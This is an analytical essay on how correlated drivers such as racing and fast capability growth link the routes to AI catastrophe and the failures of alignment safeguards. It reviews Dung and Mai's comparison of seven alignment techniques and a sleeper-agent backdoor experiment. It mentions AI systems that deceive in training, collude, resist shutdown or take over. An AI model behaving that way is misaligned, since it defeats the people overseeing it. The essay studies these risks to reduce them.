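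Two of the four other replies published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* bear directly on how the layers are connected. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a ban would give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight, so one layer could strengthen two others. But a ban lasting decades might stall alignment research. They suggest using anger over rapid job losses to build support for a ban, but admit that sudden mass unemployment could also give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and raise international tensions.

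Vredenburgh doubts that one working layer would be enough if the risk accumulates slowly. Her main comparison is with banks. Over decades they ran down their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so there were few failures to alarm regulators. This safeguard weakened as reserves fell across the system, and eventually they were so low that one shock could spread from bank to bank.

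Cappelen and colleagues respond that their model can handle slow risks. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over centuries, AI would have been powerful enough to do it, so the technical plateau would have failed by definition. This keeps the definition consistent but makes a plateau less likely than it seems to someone who imagines only a sudden takeover.

The other two replies suggest that the risk is lower. Leonard Dung, who also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, notes that many powerful AI systems might hold one another in check even if none of them shared human goals. An incomplete list of survival stories overstates the risk, and an incomplete list of ways to be destroyed understates it, so Dung suggests using the two methods as upper and lower bounds. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, though they doubt that they have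 missed much. But their figure is an upper bound only if the estimate for each layer properly accounts for the failure of the others. Overlooking the links between layers could still make the figure too low.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that conflicting goals don't show that AI would destroy humanity, since countries have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence keeps peace between countries only when their power is roughly comparable. This dispute affects how likely the alignment layer is to work, but not whether it would fail along with the other layers.

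### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai make the most detailed attempt to find out which safeguards share their holes. They examine seven techniques for aligning AI systems. Two of them are representation engineering and human feedback, the usual training on people's ratings. The other five are:

- **AI feedback:** an AI model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the student will surpass the teacher.
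- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a better system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether any of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. They answered from published research and their own reasoning, without running experiments. In the table, "yes" means the condition could make the technique fail.

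| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| Capability growth is extreme or sudden | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
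| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The written discussion is slightly more pessimistic than these marks. It describes capability growth as a definite problem for Scientist AI and amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion.

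Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. All three fail under rapid capability growth for a similar reason, which is that the supervisor falls too far behind the system it supervises. People can't reliably rate answers they can't assess. Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates. Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on each generation of models to train the next, so a large jump in capability could leave the old model unable to teach the new one. Debate might still work with a bigger gap, but there may be a limit, as Dung and Mai doubt that a gorilla could judge a debate between two humans.

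Dung and Mai recommend combining debate with representation engineering because the only definite weakness the two share is bad generalisation. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering missed, and representation engineering might still work when the human judge could no longer follow the argument. In 2025 they knew of no highly capable general system trained through debate, so the combination was untested. In their assessment, representation engineering and Scientist AI have no weakness in common, but nobody knows whether Scientist AI would fit with today's training methods.

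Some of the overlap in the table arises because Dung and Mai looked for general conditions that might defeat many techniques and set aside weaknesses peculiar to one. A "yes" also doesn't show how likely the condition is, or how often the technique would fail if the condition occurred. The table can therefore suggest where correlations might come from, but it doesn't measure them.

A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues gives more direct evidence that different safeguards can miss the same flaw. They trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, then applied human feedback, further training on good examples, and training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour could remain even after all three techniques were used together. The researchers had planted it on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such a flaw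 would arise by accident.

Overlap also affects which safeguard is worth adding. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour techniques that fail in unusual ways, sometimes over more reliable ones. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes common.

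### Racing, speed and the safeguards that remain

Two of the seven conditions correspond closely to drivers of catastrophe. Racing makes developers less willing to pay for safety, and extreme or sudden capability growth is an acute form of the speed problem. Opacity makes deception and bad generalisation more dangerous because people can't reliably detect either one inside a model.

Unlike the other conditions, racing makes companies less likely to use Scientist AI or iterated amplification without making either less effective. Both would probably produce less capable systems or cost much more. Companies keep human feedback partly because it makes a product more pleasant to use. A race therefore tends to leave them with the cheapest techniques, which also share the most weaknesses. If the race then produces a sudden jump in capability, those techniques could all fail together. Dung and Mai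 suggest that publicly funded projects might develop the costlier techniques, because they would be under less commercial pressure.

The study covers only training and design, not monitoring, safety tests or laws. These may well fail in different ways from training and design, which is a good reason to have them. But a company in a hurry can cut its tests short, and rapid progress can make a law outdated before it takes effect.

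A simple model shows how this affects the chance of catastrophe. Suppose each of the four routes has three safeguards and ends in catastrophe only if all three fail. The race is intense in 20% of futures and mild in the rest. Each safeguard fails 60% of the time when the race is intense and 10% of the time when it is mild, which averages to 20% across all futures. Given the state of the race, all the failures are independent.

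| What the forecaster assumes | Each route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards fail independently | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Racing links safeguards within each route, but the routes are independent | 4.4% | 16.5% |
| Racing links the safeguards on all four routes | 4.4% | 12.8% |

The first forecaster multiplies 20% × 20% × 20% and gets 0.8% for each route. The true figure is 4.4%, and about 98% of it comes from futures with an intense race. With each route's probability fixed at 4.4%, linking the routes lowers the total from 16.5% to 12.8%, as expected. That total is still four times what the first forecaster expected, because the race makes each route much more probable than the forecaster calculated.

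A forecaster who discovers that a route's safeguards could fail from the same cause therefore has to recalculate that route's probability before adjusting for dependence between the routes.

In the model, adding a fourth safeguard to every route reduces the total risk much more if racing doesn't weaken that safeguard. If it is as vulnerable to racing as the other three, the total falls from 12.8% to about 8.6%. If it has the same average failure rate but fails 20% of the time whether or not the race is intense, the total falls to about 3.3%.

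## Does dependence weaken the case from many routes?

A list of four routes to AI catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, can make catastrophe look very likely. A sceptic may reply that the list counts much the same danger four times. That reply, the deflationary argument, has four premises:

1. The routes share drivers, such as racing and fast capability growth.
2. Those drivers account for much of the variation in each route's probability.
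3. The probability that people give for each route already averages over good and bad states of the drivers.
4. The state of the drivers is uncertain.

Therefore, the chance of at least one catastrophe is well below what it would be if the routes were independent.

The reasoning is sound if all four premises hold, as they do in the moderate common-cause model, where the total was 26% instead of 34%. But the total can't be lower than the probability of the most likely route, so the argument can show only that the other routes add little, not that catastrophe is unlikely.

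### Independent arguments and dependent events

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their five risks independent, which seems to deny that the routes are linked. The arguments for the risks are mostly independent, since rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, but this doesn't show that the catastrophes themselves are independent.

Suppose a shopkeeper worries about a burst pipe because her plumbing is old, and about a power cut because the power lines run past tall trees. If a plumber tells her that the pipes are new, she has no reason to worry less about a power cut. But both accidents are most likely in a severe winter storm, so if she finds the shop flooded one morning, she should expect the lights to be out too.

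If someone rejects one route to catastrophe, what they should conclude about the others depends on their reason. Discovering that alignment was easy would give them no reason to worry less about misuse. Easy alignment might even make misuse more likely, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. If governments agreed on a slowdown and enforced it, misalignment and most of the other dangers would become less likely.

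Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that all five hypotheses also assume large gains in AI capability. They take this for granted because the advocates of racing, whom they argue against, already believe it. That is fair in their debate, but it means their claim of independence applies only to people who share the assumption.

Their argument also treats racing as a shared cause, since it assumes that racing increases many risks. But their conclusion doesn't require the routes to be independent. An extra route raises the total risk of catastrophe unless it leads to catastrophe only in futures where another route would cause one anyway. If racing makes every route more dangerous, that is another reason not to race.

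Sienicki and Sienicki point to another possible link. If essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. For example, a flaw in one widely used model might let criminals into a power company's systems and also cause a false alarm in an army's systems.

The routes share drivers, but the arguments for them are independent, which protects the overall case against a mistake in any one argument. For example, a fatal error in the argument for misaligned takeover would not be a reason to dismiss misuse or war.

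### How much the drivers have to matter

A driver can be very important for policy but have almost no effect on how the routes combine. In the table, four routes each have an overall probability of 10%, the driver has a 25% chance of being in its bad state, and the routes are independent within each state.

| Risk in the bad state compared with the good | Each route, good state | Each route, bad state | At least one route |
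|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 10% | 34.4% |
| 2 times as high | 8% | 16% | 33.8% |
| 5 times as high | 5% | 25% | 31.0% |
| 17 times as high | 2% | 34% | 26.1% |

If an all-out race doubled the risk from every route, preventing it would be urgent, but the dependence it created would lower the total risk by less than one percentage point. The most serious weakness of the deflationary argument is that it works only if shared causes have much larger effects than this.

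Saeri and colleagues' 2025 survey of 272 experts gives a rough idea of how much one driver, government and company policy, might matter. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The survey had three rounds, and in the later ones the experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's ratings and reasons.

When the experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks instead of business as usual, their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, and from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power. If the two scenarios are equally likely and these three risks are independent within each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37.5%. Averaging the two estimates for each risk and ignoring that all three depend on the same scenario gives almost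 the same result, 37.9%.

The calculation probably understates the dependence, because each expert's figures already average over everything else they were unsure about, including how fast AI will improve. The reductions in average severity were also suspiciously even, ranging from 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale across all 24 risks. Better policy may help against every risk by a similar amount, or the experts may simply have lowered each answer a little.

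AI becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is a better candidate for a driver with a very large effect. If four routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe and all depend on AI reaching that level, a 25% chance of reaching it gives a total risk of about 22%, as in the earlier example. A 75% chance gives about 33%, close to the 34.4% for independent routes. So dependence greatly lowers the total only when the state the routes depend on is fairly unlikely but very dangerous.

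The deflationary argument is therefore strongest for someone who doubts that AI will ever become that powerful but thinks it would be extremely dangerous if it did. It is much weaker for someone who expects powerful AI but thinks each route is fairly unlikely even then.

### What published estimates average over

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 90% are overall probabilities for the misalignment route, so in principle they account for both good and bad states of every driver. Other well-known estimates are conditional, meaning they assume something about the future.

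*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, estimates that if someone builds AGI by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one without loss of control. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come partly from predictions made before most of the recent progress in AI. But the method shows how hard it is to recover a driver's effect from a published estimate.

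The essay divides AGI catastrophes by how intense the competition is, how quickly AI improves, whether one AI system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. It assigns 60% of the catastrophes to intense competition and 40% to mild competition. Every branch assumes that a catastrophe has happened, so these figures alone don't show that competition is dangerous. If competition were also intense in 60% of all futures with AGI, its intensity would make no difference to the risk. If it were intense in only 40%, catastrophe would be 2.25 times as likely under intense competition as under mild competition. The essay doesn't estimate how common intense competition is across all futures with AGI.

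The essay's two categories also can't overlap. If a misaligned system corrupted public debate until a nuclear war broke out, the disaster would count only as a loss of control. The two probabilities can therefore be added to give 11.7%, and that total needs no reduction for dependence.

Saeri and colleagues' business-as-usual figures assume that nobody adds new measures against AI risks, so they don't average over good and bad policy. Someone who expects policy to improve should lower each figure before considering how the risks combine.

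The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, but these figures don't establish the overall chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they didn't assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are likely correlated. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If every other catastrophe happened only alongside the most probable one, the chance would be 21.5%. The survey's results are compatible with any total in that range. Different people also rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 experts for each, so the 24 figures don't describe one group's view of the future.

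Some forecasts therefore already include the drivers, while others don't. Correcting a forecast based on too calm a world raises the total, as the earlier example showed. If the assumed world was too dangerous, averaging over better states lowers each estimate, and dependence may then lower the total further.

### What is still uncertain at the end of 2026

People know much more about some of the drivers than they did a few years ago. In 2022, forecasters could reasonably wonder whether AI would ever do much research. AI agents are now speeding up research at the leading companies, so it is harder to believe that AI will stop improving too soon for any of the routes to lead to catastrophe.

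This weakens the deflationary argument but is hardly reassuring. In the moderate common-cause model, learning that the driver was in its bad state made the routes independent but raised the total probability of catastrophe from 26% to 81%.

However, nobody knows how long AI progress can continue at its present pace, whether the leading companies will agree to slow down together, or whether Congress will pass one of the bills before it. Better tools for reading neural networks may or may not make up for the decline of models' written reasoning as a guide to what they do.

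The argument depends on the state of these drivers during the years when a catastrophe could happen, not only today. A race that is intense in December 2026 might be much calmer in 2030 if the United States and China reached an agreement. So enough uncertainty remains to make the routes dependent. But the uncertainty about whether AI will become powerful, which gave the deflationary argument much of its strength, has shrunk the most.

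### Correlated forecasters and correlated events

Surveys might seem to measure how strongly the routes depend on one another. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for the other two.

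That is a correlation among forecasters, not among events. Suppose an optimist gives a 2% chance to a nuclear catastrophe and 2% to an AI catastrophe, while a pessimist gives 20% to each. Their answers to the two questions are perfectly correlated. Yet they may both believe that the catastrophes are independent, in which case the optimist's chance of at least one is about 4% and the pessimist's is 36%. The correlation between their answers doesn't show whether a nuclear war would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

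The correlation does matter to a third person who can't decide which of them to believe. If she trusts them equally, she gives each catastrophe an 11% chance. If one then happened, she would have more reason to trust the pessimist, and her estimate for the other catastrophe would rise to about 18%. The events are dependent for her because she is unsure whose view is right, just as the investors were unsure whether their geologist was an optimist.

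The tournament shows how persistent such differences in outlook can be. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared, so these figures are now historical. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group moved the other much.

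The way people express probabilities may also link their answers. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that he or she thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants. If percentages lead some people to overstate small risks more than others do, those people will give high estimates for every danger, whether or not the dangers share causes.

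The tournament's totals don't reveal the dependence either. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Their sum is less than half of the 1% median for extinction from all causes. One person's total could not consistently exceed the sum of the parts if the list of causes were complete, but this list omits some causes, and each median may come from a different person.

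The older survey that Martin describes, which divided AI catastrophes among five scenarios and an "other" category, has a different problem, which is that its respondents disagreed sharply. The organisers sent it to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

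The survey told respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. This assumption can make independent events look negatively related. For example, a car's fuel level is normally unrelated to the state of its battery. But if the car won't start, and the only possible causes are a flat battery and an empty tank, learning that the tank is empty makes a flat battery less likely, because the empty tank already explains the problem.

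Suppose two independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. If we know only that a catastrophe has happened, each route has about a 53% chance of being involved. If we then learn that the first route was involved, the chance for the second drops back to 10%. A survey that assumes a catastrophe has happened therefore can't show whether the routes were linked beforehand.

None of these studies measures the dependence between routes. A more useful survey would ask the same people for the chance of each route and the chance of at least one, then ask for both estimates again assuming the race had eased. Comparing each person's estimate for at least one route with their estimates for the individual routes would show how much overlap they expect. The survey would still measure only people's beliefs about the dependence.

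### Soares and the things that must go right

The deflationary argument also applies to lists of problems within one route. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, by Soares, posting as So8res (2022), applies it to his own list of things that must go right. He attributed the correlation between the items to a general lack of competence, and cited as evidence the American government's response to Covid-19, which included banning private testing and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. The one discovery he said would undo his argument is that humanity is about to become much more competent about AGI than about everything else.

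Even if his low opinion of governments is right, several of his conditions are likely once others hold. If a leading company is several years ahead and has a careful team and managers who can recognise a real solution, it will probably also notice warning signs and guard its secrets. Treating these conditions as independent makes survival look less likely than it is.

Suppose survival requires ten conditions to hold, each with an 80% chance. If they were independent, the chance of survival would be about 11%. But if only four are independent, and each of the other six has a 97% chance of holding once those four do, the chance is about 34%. Listing one kind of competence as six separate conditions does not make catastrophe more likely.

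The conditions can also substitute for one another. Soares accepts that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good teamwork or worldwide coordination. A world that failed at coordination might still survive, so the chance of survival could be higher than the chance that every item on the list goes right.

A commenter called titotal objected that the list also leaves out a step on the way to ruin, in which an early misaligned AI defeats humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is far from the best possible. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice. This is good evidence that machines can far surpass people at a well-defined task, but weaker evidence about a struggle for control of the world, where an AI would also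 need resources and people could resist.

These replies are a reason to put the chance of ruin below what the length of the list suggests, but they don't show that it is low. Someone who thinks the four main conditions each have a 30% chance would still expect ruin almost every time.

Looking at one AI project at a time can also understate the risk. For a single project to cause a catastrophe, its system must have dangerous goals, escape control and be powerful enough to win. But the world may build many such systems, and one catastrophe would be enough. If each of 20 projects had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%. The projects are not independent, because a method that aligns one system may well work on the next. The overall chance is therefore probably lower than 64%, though it could still be far above 5%.

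### Sceptics who multiply

Dependence creates the opposite problem for sceptics who multiply the probabilities of each step needed for a catastrophe. A sceptic who names six steps and gives each a 50% chance would put the risk at 1.6%. If the steps share a cause, this figure may be far too low.

For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability that all six happen is about 27%, 17 times the sceptic's figure, because the steps tend to happen together. Carlsmith avoids this error by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

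The same rule applies to safeguards that must all fail for a disaster to happen, which is why Dung and Mai want developers to proceed more cautiously if alignment techniques tend to fail together.

A sceptic who uses shared drivers to lower the total risk from several routes must therefore also use them when estimating the risk from each route. Suppose each of four routes needs three steps, and the steps have the same 90% and 10% chances as before.

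| How the sceptic treats the shared driver | Each route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it everywhere | 12.5% | 41% |
| Uses it to link the steps within each route only | 36.5% | 84% |
| Uses it to link both the steps and the routes | 36.5% | 50% |

The deflationary argument is right to reduce 84% to 50%. But a sceptic who had started from 41% would have to raise the estimate.
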